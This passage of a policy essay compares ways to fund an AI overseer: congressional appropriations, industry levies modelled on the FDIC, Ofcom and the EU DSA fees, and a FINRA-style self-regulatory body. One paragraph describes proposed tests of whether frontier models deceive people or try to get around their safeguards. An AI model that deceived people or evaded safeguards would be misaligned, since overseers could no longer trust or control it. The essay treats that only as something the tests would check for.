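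Those who pay for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission face a much more visible bill. The commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) applies a newer law, which raised the licensees' share of the budget from about 90 percent to about 100 percent but excludes the cost of certain activities. The industry must therefore pay roughly $820 million of the $971.5 million budget for 2026. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) reports the commission's estimate that $189.4 million will come from charges for particular services and $630.3 million from annual fees. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* puts the annual fee for an operating reactor at $5.55 million.

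The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now charges $337 an hour for its services. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*, applicants with advanced reactor designs pay only $154 an hour for certain work, which makes it cheaper for new companies to enter the industry. An AI overseer could offer a similar discount. The companies that fund it would be more like reactor owners than shareholders, because there would be only a few of them, each with a bill large enough to be worth fighting.

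The firms can't withhold money from either agency after an unwelcome decision, but their payments don't protect the agencies from politicians. Share-sale fees covered the SEC's entire budget in fiscal year 2025. Yet GAO (2026) found that about 18 percent of its employees left that year, most of them with an incentive to leave voluntarily, as the SEC carried out executive orders and other instructions from the administration. The president has proposed $2.08 billion for the SEC in 2027, down from the $2.2 billion it spent in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026). Chief Investment Officer's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC* quotes a plan to "begin hiring in areas that support the administration's agenda" as other staff leave.

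A defender of the democratic argument could answer that voters are entitled to elect a government that wants a smaller SEC. That is a fair reply to complaints about a budget cut Congress voted for, but it doesn't address the departures of 2025, which began with the president's orders.

### Late budgets, shutdowns and riders

The SEC's 2026 budget became law on February 3, four months into the year it covers. The SEC's fee on share sales stayed at zero until April, so people who sold shares between then and the end of August paid for the whole year. Based on the SEC's forecasts, a fee spread over all twelve months would have been about $8.40 per million dollars of sales, well under half the actual rate.

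A late budget could seriously harm an AI overseer, because stopgap laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's funding and forbid new projects. If the overseer's costs rose from $100 million to $120 million because it had to test a new generation of models, four months on the old budget would leave it almost $7 million short.

Sometimes Congress does not even pass a stopgap. Much of the federal government closed for 43 days from October 1, 2025, and the SEC furloughed roughly 90% of its staff. Another, much shorter gap followed at the end of January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested that developers submit models for testing at least 30 days before release (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). A shutdown as long as the one in 2025 would outlast a 30-day testing period. American law lets agencies keep working without an appropriation in emergencies that threaten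 life or property, but routine tests of a new model might not qualify.

Congress could fix much of this without giving up its vote. It already approves most money for veterans' health care a year ahead, so the hospitals stay open during a shutdown. It could do the same for the overseer, or fund it for two years at a time. The Constitution limits army appropriations to two years, and because Americans elect a new House every two years, each House would vote once on the overseer's budget. To avoid a shutdown every second autumn, the law would also have to continue the old budget until Congress passed a new one.

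Longer funding terms protect the overseer better against retaliation, but they can leave it short of money. If its costs started at $100 million and grew 20 percent a year, it would need $364 million over three years, and a fixed three-year grant of $300 million would run out less than seven months into the third year. A legislature that votes every year can respond to rising costs sooner if it chooses to.

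Multi-year money protects less against riders, the conditions that legislators attach to spending bills. Sidak complains in *The President's Power of the Purse* that Congress learned during the Reagan years to intimidate the executive by repeating the words "Provided, that no funds shall be spent". Starting in late 2015, for example, a rider stopped the SEC for years from completing any rule that would make companies disclose their political spending. A few members can often get a condition through that would fail on its own, because it is part of a bill that must pass to keep the government open. This weakens the usual defence of riders, which is that both chambers have to pass them like any other law.

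Firms can also use the yearly budget vote to lobby for a smaller budget. A large AI developer would gain far more from a weaker overseer than from a lower fee, since a few weeks' delay to a major product could cost it more than the whole fee. Supporters of annual votes can say that this lobbying at least leads to a recorded decision by legislators whom voters can remove, while pressure on an agency's staff rarely does.

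All of these replies assume that the executive spends what the legislature votes. *The Power of the Purse III* (2026), a post on a constitutional law blog, argues that the White House budget office now uses apportionment, its power to release agencies' money in stages, to impose restrictions that depart dramatically from what Congress enacted. Agencies have learned that they must please the budget office rather than Congress. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) describes an unusually large number of lawsuits over President Trump's challenge to Congress's spending power, and lower courts have begun to drop their traditional reluctance to intervene. While that conflict lasts, a yearly vote gives Congress less control over an agency, and the president more, than Stith supposes.

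### What governments have voted for AI

The closest thing to a federal AI overseer in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Congress gave its forerunner up to $10 million for 2024. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the House science committee advanced in June, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. A draft of another House bill would have authorised $100 million a year, but the version introduced in July as the FRONTIER Act authorises no funding.

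The June bill follows the democratic argument closely. The Commerce Department would have to report the centre's budget, goals and measures of success to two congressional committees each year, and the centre would close after five years unless Congress renewed it. The centre could pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns. But legislators would be supervising a testing laboratory more than a regulator, because the centre could not make or enforce rules and developers would submit their models voluntarily.

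The centre's leadership has been unstable. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice as director, Colin Burns, because he had once worked at Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the centre tests. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the standards agency that houses the centre, took over temporarily. A guaranteed budget would not have prevented any of this, because the administration chooses the director.

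Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, over four times the amount in the June bill, even though Britain's economy is much smaller. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for the most capable models, had more than 125 staff that year. It is part of the European Commission, whose yearly budgets must fit within spending limits that governments agree for seven years at a time.

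The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, or $19 million a day. The June bill would give the American centre roughly that daily amount for a whole year. The centre doesn't need to match a developer's spending, because testing a model costs far less than training one, but it does have to rent the same kind of chips and recruit from the same small group of people.

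## The case for a compulsory levy on the supervised firms

Five frontier developers could easily afford to share the $100 million cost of an overseer. Supporters of a levy argue that the developers also ought to pay, because they collect the revenue from frontier models while people who never bought anything from them bear part of the risk. A levy puts the cost of inspections into the price of the developers' products, which taxpayers would subsidise if the treasury paid instead.

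Britain applied this reasoning to its Online Safety Act 2023, under which the communications regulator, Ofcom, supervises social media and search companies. The government's *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act* argues that companies earning revenue from online services should cover the costs of regulating them, which makes the system "cost neutral to the exchequer".

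A levy can also grow with the industry. As developers release more models and earn more from them, an overseer can collect more and hire more examiners without persuading an appropriations committee. Legislators also can't cut its funding in a yearly vote, provided the law lets the overseer both set its charges and spend the proceeds, as it does for the OCC but not the SEC.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants the United States to license frontier developers, gives another reason for charging them. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes fees like those the Food and Drug Administration collects, partly "to ensure prompt regulatory action". A developer that needs a licence to release a model would want the overseer to have enough staff to decide quickly, so it would have some reason to support a larger budget, but much less reason to pay for surprise inspections.

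One objection to a levy is that everybody gains if an overseer prevents a catastrophe, so everybody should pay. The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a compromise. It lets the European Commission charge the largest online platforms for supervising them. The Commission spent €46.1 million on enforcing the act in 2025, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Platforms' fees covered €42.6 million of that. The EU budget paid the rest, for work such as general policy guidance and help with enforcement against companies that don't pay the fee. An AI overseer could likewise use public money to study models whose developers it has no power to charge, such as foreign models that anybody can download.

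### Two ways to calculate the bill

Under the first method, somebody fixes the overseer's budget and the firms split it in proportion to some measure of their size, called the base:

firm's fee = B × x / X

B is the budget, x the firm's own base and X the total base of all the firms that pay. Under the second method, the law or the overseer fixes a rate, r, and applies it to each firm's base:

firm's fee = r × x

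If the levy is a fixed rate r on the industry's total base X, the overseer's income is r × X, so it rises and falls with the industry. Suppose the base is revenue and the five developers earn $100 billion between them, $40 billion of it at the largest. If a fixed budget of $100 million is divided in proportion to revenue, the largest developer pays $40 million. It pays the same under a fixed rate of 0.1 percent. The two methods give different results once revenue changes.

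| Developers' total revenue | Income when they split a $100m budget | Rate they end up paying | Income at a fixed rate of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50bn | $100m | 0.2% | $50m |
| $100bn | $100m | 0.1% | $100m |
| $200bn | $100m | 0.05% | $200m |

In a slump, a levy at a fixed rate would force the overseer to dismiss examiners just when developers short of cash might be cutting their own safety teams. Dividing a set budget among the firms avoids this because the firms bear the risk of a bad year. But somebody has to set the budget, and if that is the legislature, the overseer again depends on a yearly vote. A fixed rate needs no yearly decision, but the revenue it raises will keep up with the overseer's costs only by luck. If those costs grow 20 percent a year, revenue has to grow as fast.

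It seems most sensible for the overseer to set its budget and for the firms to split it, with a legal ceiling on the levy rate. The ceiling reassures developers that the budget can't grow without limit, and legislators need to revisit it only if the overseer reaches it.

Profit is a poor base for the levy, because a developer that spends heavily on new models may make none for years. Computing power is closer to the source of the risk, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Revenue is the easiest to check because it appears in audited accounts, but a company such as Google also earns a great deal from products that have little to do with frontier models.

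### What banks pay the FDIC

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures Americans' bank deposits and supervises many of the banks. It charges them a rate. The base is the bank's total assets minus its tangible equity, which is the owners' stake without items such as goodwill that would be worth little if the bank failed. A bank with assets of $100 billion and tangible equity of $10 billion, charged 5 hundredths of a percent, pays:

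($100 billion − $10 billion) × 0.0005 = $45 million a year

A bank's assets minus its equity are roughly what it owes to others, and so what they could lose. Riskier banks pay a higher rate, which depends partly on examiners' ratings.

The FDIC is an imperfect model for an AI overseer because most of the example bank's $45 million goes into an insurance fund, which repays depositors when banks fail. Banks paid roughly $13 billion in assessments in 2024, while the FDIC's operating expenses were a little over $2 billion. At that ratio, less than $10 million of the bank's payment covers staff and other running costs.

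The fund also makes the FDIC's charges unsteady. For about ten years from 1996, the law barred the FDIC from charging healthy, well-run banks while the fund was above its target, and more than nine in ten banks paid nothing. The FDIC could still pay its examiners because the fund earned interest, but an overseer with a levy and no fund would have had to close.

An overseer could build a smaller fund in the same way. If each of the five developers paid an extra $8 million a year, the overseer would have a $200 million reserve after five years, enough to cover two years of spending, and no legislature would have to fund the reserve in one vote.

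Charging riskier firms more is harder to copy. An overseer that raised a developer's rate whenever it found weak safeguards would make money by finding fault, much like one that kept its fines. It could avoid this by fixing the total levy and changing only each developer's share. Two developers with equal revenue would normally split a $40 million levy evenly. If the overseer judged one of them twice as risky as the other, that developer would pay $26.7 million and the other $13.3 million, but the overseer would still collect $40 million.

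### Three British levies

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority takes no money from taxpayers. It sets its own budget after consulting the public, divides the cost among groups of firms according to the work it expects each group to cause, and then splits each group's share among its firms by size. Insurers, for instance, pay partly according to their premiums. Tens of thousands of firms contribute, so the authority hardly depends on any one of them.

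The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditors, also charges people who rely on audits. According to the FRC's *Funding* page, the law requires the audit profession to contribute, while other groups, including listed companies, insurers, public bodies and large pension schemes, pay under an arrangement agreed with the government. Pension schemes with at least 5,000 members pay £3.40 per 100 members in 2026/27, so the smallest pay £170.

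An AI overseer could ask for similar sums from hospitals or banks that build services on frontier models, since they benefit from knowing that the models are safe. That would spread the cost and give the overseer some payers who want strict examinations. But the money would be less secure if payment were voluntary. In 2018 an independent review of the FRC by Sir John Kingman recommended replacing its voluntary levy with a statutory one.

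Ofcom's fees are the newest of the three and the closest to what an AI overseer would need, because a small number of very large technology companies pay much of the total. Ofcom divides its online safety costs by the combined qualifying worldwide revenue of the companies that pay, and charges each company the resulting percentage of its own qualifying revenue. According to Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025), a company pays if its qualifying worldwide revenue is at least £250 million, unless it earns less than £10 million from British users. More than 40 companies notified Ofcom for the first year. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act fees regime kicks off* (2026) gives Ofcom's advance estimate of the rate as 0.02 to 0.03 percent, or £2 million to £3 million for a company with £10 billion of qualifying revenue.

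Ofcom and ministers share control of these fees. *Duties of providers of regulated services*, the part of the act that deals with fees, requires the total to equal Ofcom's yearly online safety costs. A minister decides which firms are large enough to pay. In a letter published as *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, Kendall (2025) agreed to the £250 million threshold that Ofcom had recommended. Ofcom must also keep its spending under a cap agreed with the government, so ministers could hold its budget down, as Congress can with the SEC's.

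The fees also took a long time to arrive. Ofcom could not charge anyone until regulations had set the threshold and its own *Statement of Charging Principles* was in force. It sent the first invoices in October 2026, three years after the act became law, and until then it had to use other income, mainly from radio spectrum licences. A new AI overseer would have no other licence income, so it would need public money or a loan to get started, even if developers will eventually fund it.

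Revenue is also hard to measure. Companies have to count only revenue connected with the regulated parts of their services, and divide mixed revenue on a "just and reasonable basis". When the first returns came in, Ofcom had to send some companies formal demands for more information, and it has since reminded all companies to explain their calculations. It expects them to include money from an unregulated service if they wouldn't have earned it without a regulated one. An AI overseer would find it harder still to divide the revenue of Google, which puts its models into its search engine and office software.

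Meta has gone to the High Court to challenge the use of worldwide revenue in setting Ofcom's fees. Its lawyer warned that companies such as Meta could end up "bearing the vast majority of Ofcom's costs" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta challenges Ofcom’s online safety fine maths in UK court*). Meta wants fees to reflect the regulated services in the countries where they operate. Ofcom replies that it "struck a careful balance".

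Suppose only two companies pay, and Ofcom needs £66 million. Company A earns £100 billion worldwide and £4 billion in Britain, while Company B earns £10 billion worldwide and £2 billion in Britain. If they split the cost by worldwide revenue, A pays £60 million and B £6 million. If they split it by British revenue, A pays £44 million and B £22 million. If the court changes the base, Ofcom will have to send new bills but will still collect the same total.

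The court had not ruled on the fees by the start of November, according to InternetUA's *Meta, TikTok та X програли суд проти британського регулятора* (2026). Two weeks after the hearing, it rejected a separate challenge by Meta, TikTok and X to Ofcom's demands for data, as reported in The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026).

### Who may set a levy in the United States

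American agencies cannot decide on their own to bill an industry. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the Federal Communications Commission tried to recover the full cost of regulating cable television by charging operators 30 cents a year for each subscriber, under a general 1952 law that lets agencies charge for their services. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court told the commission to reconsider the charge. The court reasoned that a fee pays for a benefit to the payer, such as a licence that a firm applied for, while making firms pay for benefits to the public resembles a tax. It would not read a general law about fees as giving agencies that power. On the same day, it stopped the Federal Power Commission from using the 1952 law to bill whole industries.

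Under these rulings, CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, could probably charge a developer for a test the developer requested. It could not bill every developer for its overheads unless Congress passed a law allowing it.

Congress would have a great deal of freedom in designing a levy. In the 1980s it told the Secretary of Transportation to make pipeline operators pay for a federal safety programme. The law specified who would pay, allowed charges based on volume, mileage or revenue, and capped the total at 105 percent of the programme's appropriation. One operator argued that Congress could not delegate its power to tax in this way. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. It held that Congress may delegate the power to set such a charge under the same rules as any other power, whether the charge is called a fee or a tax.

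The court went further in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned the charge on phone companies' revenue that pays for telephone and internet subsidies. Consumers' Research, a conservative non-profit group, argued that Congress had to set a rate or a maximum sum itself. The court rejected that argument by six votes to three. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to raise what was "sufficient" for defined purposes, and the majority read that word to mean that the commission may raise no less and no more than it needs.

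A law that made frontier developers pay the reasonable costs of examining their models would therefore probably survive, even without a dollar limit. Adding a limit would still be an easy precaution, because three justices wanted a stricter rule in 2025, and an overseer funded only by the levy would lose its examiners if a court struck the levy down.

### What happened to the EU's fees

Under the European Commission's (2023) rules for platform fees, each platform's share depends on its average number of monthly users in the EU, but no company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income in the previous year. A company that made a loss therefore pays nothing. When Meta first sued over the fees in 2024, it complained that this left profitable companies to pay more than their share. The same ceiling could exempt an AI developer with hundreds of millions of users because it had spent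 all its revenue on its next model.

The legal challenge to the fees succeeded on a narrower point, how the Commission counted users. The EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) records that the Commission relied on data from two outside companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, and set out its method in an annex to each platform's bill. In September 2025 the court annulled the 2023 decisions that set the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgments, *Digital Services Act* (2025), the method was so essential to the fee that the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, which requires a more formal procedure.

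The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. It kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments become final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly and issue new bills. By the end of March 2026, both judgments were under appeal and nine more cases over the 2024 and 2025 fees were pending. Meta, Google, Amazon and TikTok are among the companies suing, and MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that they also object to the use of profits from the whole corporate group.

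The companies kept paying while they sued. The European Commission charged €54.8 million in 2025, and every platform paid by the December 31 deadline. This is encouraging for an AI overseer, since several of these companies also develop frontier models and have shown that they would rather challenge a bill in court than refuse to pay it. But the Commission would have been in a much weaker position if the court had ordered an immediate refund. A law can reduce that risk by fully setting out the method for calculating the levy before the first bill and by requiring firms to pay while they appeal.

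The Commission had more trouble spending the money than collecting it. It expected to spend €58.2 million on supervision in 2025 but spent €15.7 million less, partly because it hired 80 new staff later than planned. It will count the surplus towards its costs for 2027. An AI overseer could easily fall behind on hiring too.

### Levies in AI laws and bills

The main federal proposal, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), makes little use of a levy. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), its sponsors drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to register and pay a fee each year. A developer counts as large if it has had more than $50 million of revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A large developer that did not register and pay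 could not lawfully develop or operate a frontier model, and would risk a penalty of $10,000 a day.

The fee would cover only the cost of running the register, which lists developers' names, addresses, owners and contacts. It might pay for a few clerks. The bill also creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write safety requirements, license private verifiers and review reports of serious incidents. No levy would fund this work, so the office would depend on appropriations from Congress.

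Developers would pay directly for most of the checking. Each large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not tie any payment to the audit's result. Developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough and report at least every six months.

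The bill bans tying auditors' pay to results but has no rule on verifiers' pay, though the developer that retains a verifier would presumably pay it. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest and the disclosure of funding, and could use them to close this gap. Verifiers would also have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry, which may be difficult for an organisation whose only clients are AI developers. The Government Accountability Office would report on that independence every year.

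With a levy, the Under Secretary could charge each developer the expected cost of verification, choose the verifier and pay it from the proceeds. The developer would pay about the same, but it could no longer replace a verifier whose findings it disliked. Other industries provide plenty of evidence on whether auditors go easy on clients who pay them.

The number of developers paying under the bill could also fall over time. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, some could drop off the register and stop paying.

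Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees on July 23, and it had gone no further by early September. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

New York has already created an office to oversee frontier developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it was due to take effect at the start of 2027. The office belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long charged banks and insurers for its running costs. Large developers will apparently share the new office's costs in a similar way, which would make this the closest American example of the levy described here.

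The FRONTIER Act might end the levy. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the RAISE Act as one of its targets. If the RAISE Act's duties were removed, the state office would have little left to charge for. Developers would then pay a fee that covers a federal register instead of a levy that covers the whole cost of a state office.

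A proposed ballot initiative in California has the most complete levy of the three. *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), from the California Legislative Analyst's Office, describes a new commission that would certify frontier companies each year and could delay increases in their models' capabilities. Companies would pay a registration fee and then a yearly assessment of up to 0.5 percent of their revenue from California. In some cases the commission could instead base the assessment on a company's spending on AI research in the state, so a developer with little revenue could still have to pay.

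The analyst expects the measure to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. To raise $50 million at the maximum rate, the commission would need to charge companies with a combined $10 billion of Californian revenue. If registration fees fell short at the start, the state could lend the commission up to $10 million, which it would repay with interest within three years of the first assessments. The loan would solve the problem Ofcom had, although $10 million would not pay for much testing if the commission wanted to test models itself.

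The initiative's weak point is that penalties would go into the same fund as the assessments. The commission could fine a company up to 20 percent of its California revenue for certain violations, which is 40 times the highest yearly assessment. One large fine could pay for the commission for years, so companies would have reason to suspect its motives for fining them. The drafters could avoid this by sending fines to the state's general fund.

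## The case for a body the industry pays for and helps to run

Under a compulsory levy, developers pay for the overseer but have no say in how it spends the money. Supporters of self-regulation would also let developers sit on the overseer's board and help write its tests. They argue that the people who build frontier models understand them best, and that a private body can hire and spend more freely than a government agency. Most model their proposals on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers.

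### FINRA's money

FINRA is a private, not-for-profit company, but federal law requires most firms that trade shares for the public to belong to it. It writes rules for its members, examines the firms, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. The SEC must approve most of the rules, hears appeals against penalties and inspects FINRA's work. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 brokers, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

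The table shows its income for 2025. The first two figures come from FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026).

| Source | 2025 ($ million) |
| --- | --- |
| Yearly assessment on each firm's gross revenue | 524.6 |
| Yearly charge for each registered broker | 123.0 |
| Fee on trading, plus smaller regulatory fees | 493.3 |
| Rebates to member firms | −150.0 |
| User fees for registration, exams, arbitration and other services | 386.5 |
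| Work for stock exchanges and other regulators | 285.6 |
| Fines | 77.6 |
| Total before investment income | 1,740.6 |

FINRA charges fixed rates, so its income rises and falls with market activity. In 2023 its operating costs of $1,208 million exceeded its operating revenue of $1,142 million. In March 2024 its board approved several years of fee increases. Then trading boomed, and by 2025 FINRA was collecting more than it needed. It returned $50 million of its 2024 fees and $100 million of its 2025 fees to its members.

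FINRA's board approves each new fee and files it with the SEC, which publishes it for public comment. A fee change can usually take effect as soon as it is filed, although the SEC can suspend it within 60 days. Congress doesn't vote on the fees or the budget, so FINRA can keep paying its examiners during a government shutdown.

FINRA also has something close to the endowment described earlier. Its reserves stood at $2.3 billion at the end of 2025, and most of that money originally came from selling its stake in Nasdaq between 2000 and 2006. It aims to keep at least a year's spending in reserve. It puts any shares it directly owns in banks and brokers in a blind trust so that its examiners can't know which ones it owns. An AI body could copy the blind trust, but it would need another way to fund its reserves because it would have no stake in an exchange to sell.

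Unlike Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, FINRA keeps all the fines it collects. It tries to limit the temptation this creates by assuming in its operating budget that it will impose none, and by ignoring fines when it sets pay. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists four permitted uses:

- equipment and one-off projects that improve oversight or help firms comply;
- education for investors and firms, and training for FINRA's own staff;
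- projects that new legal, regulatory or audit requirements make necessary;
- topping up reserves that have fallen too low.

These rules weaken the incentive to impose fines but don't remove it. In 2025 FINRA spent $84.9 million on projects that fines could pay for, and it imposed $74.2 million in fines. (The table's slightly higher figure includes profits that offenders had to give up.) FINRA paid the remaining $10.7 million from reserves and surplus income, so another $10 million in fines would have let it keep $10 million of that money.

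### Who sits on the board

FINRA's board had 23 members on June 30, 2026: twelve public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive. The public governors must have no material business relationship with a brokerage firm. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Large firms choose three, mid-sized firms one and small firms three. In April there were 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones, so a large firm's vote counted about 18 times as much as a small firm's.

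The board itself appoints the remaining industry governors and all the public ones, from candidates its nominating committee recommends. Several public governors are former regulators, including two former directors of an SEC division. Others used to work for the industry, including a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley. The chair is an industry governor, Scott Curtis of the brokerage firm Raymond James, whom the board re-elected this summer.

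Public governors hold only a narrow majority. If all 23 governors vote, the ten from industry need just two more votes to win. They also have a direct interest in the budget, because FINRA can return surplus money to their firms. The rebates are weak evidence of industry influence, since FINRA attributes them to unexpectedly high fee income. But FINRA also reduced its staff of 4,200 by about 500 in 2025, mostly through a voluntary buyout, and planned to spend about 10 percent less on operations in 2026 than it had budgeted the year before. Its member firms would benefit if these savings led to lower fees.

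### What Demis Hassabis proposed

In July 2026, Google DeepMind head Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a Frontier AI Standards Body. It would work much like FINRA, under federal supervision, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. The developer would share the model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would then test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. At first the body would consult developers when designing these tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass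 them. It would update the tests often, perhaps every quarter.

Developers would take part voluntarily until the tests had proved effective. After that, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis writes that the funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because the body must attract some of the world's best technical staff and buy enough computing power for large-scale testing. FINRA, which is funded by industry, reported spending $216.3 million on cloud computing and software in 2025, more than ten times the yearly budget that the House science committee's June bill would authorise for CAISI. Its chief executive received a $1.1 million salary in 2026 and a $2.5 million bonus. FINRA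 still admits it can't match the share awards some private firms offer, and an AI body would face a much wider gap.

This is a good argument for charging developers, but not for giving them seats on the board. A public overseer funded by a levy could rent the same chips, and Congress could exempt it from normal government pay scales, as it has done for bank regulators. A better reason to give developers seats is that they know how their models work and may cooperate more readily with a body they helped to design, but an overseer can consult them without letting them vote on its budget.

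### From a White House plan to a voluntary accord

The Trump administration was already working on something similar. According to a Bloomberg report published by Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Bloomberg added that it was unclear who would fund the new body and what role the SEC would play in overseeing AI companies.

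The industry had its own reasons to want a new system. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. A standing body with published tests would at least let developers know what to expect.

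Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, endorsed Hassabis's idea. Kahn reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful" and that Elon Musk considered it a good starting point. David Sacks, who had been the administration's AI adviser and usually opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation.

Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026. The administration drafted an executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but the order stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. An order alone would probably not have settled the funding, because under the Supreme Court's 1974 rulings on fees, an agency needs authority from Congress before it can bill a whole industry. Developers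 would have had to pay voluntarily.

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord instead. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk among the signatories. Each company promised to set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and create a board committee to study the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also predicted the companies would be "policing each other".

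None of these promises requires a shared fund. Each company would presumably pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please its client. A FINRA for AI would avoid this problem, because developers would pay the body and the body would choose who examined them. The accord allows for laws later, but until one passes, a company can change its auditor or withdraw.

Five days after the signing, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the FINRA model well. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumers and religious groups, among others. The article mentions no budget for the task force and no power to charge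 developers. The task force reports to Trump and Wiles, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

### Is FINRA too lenient?

Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving the firms that fund it instead of the investors it should protect. Whistleblowers have complained that it does little about problem brokers at big firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low. He believes some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to follow the rules.

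Bennett's criticism carries more weight than Warren's because Bennett did the job. An AI body would share the problem Bennett raises, because a $5 million fine would mean very little to a developer with $40 billion of revenue. The body would need either far larger fines or the power to delay a release.

The most specific evidence comes from SLCG Economic Consulting, which studied a rule that lets FINRA label high-risk firms as "restricted" to warn investors. Kahn reports that no firm was labeled in the rule's first year. SLCG used public records of complaints, regulatory events and brokers' past employers to identify at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

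That finding is suggestive, but one year is a short test because the rule gives a firm time to contest the label and one chance to avoid it by cutting brokers. SLCG also works for law firms that bring securities cases, and its count of 13 depends on its own reading of the public record. Even if FINRA was too cautious, the finding can't show why. FINRA may have been protecting its members or just moving slowly.

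FINRA's overall enforcement figures are also inconclusive. It brought 431 disciplinary cases in 2025, down 22 percent from 552 the year before, according to figures compiled by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland and reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The number has fallen steadily for a decade. But FINRA collected $11.6 million more in fines in 2025 than the year before, and it expanded a programme that lets firms fix problems informally. Fewer cases could mean better behaviour, weaker enforcement or more use of that programme.

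Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Graham Steele (2026) makes a wider objection in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*. Steele accepts that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow part in overseeing AI, but argues from the history of financial regulation that they can't replace public oversight.

A post by the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) gives some history that supports Steele. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. The SEC was supposed to keep its powers in reserve, like a loaded shotgun "behind the door", as its chairman William O. Douglas put it. Self-regulation turned out to have gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve, change and enforce the exchanges' rules.

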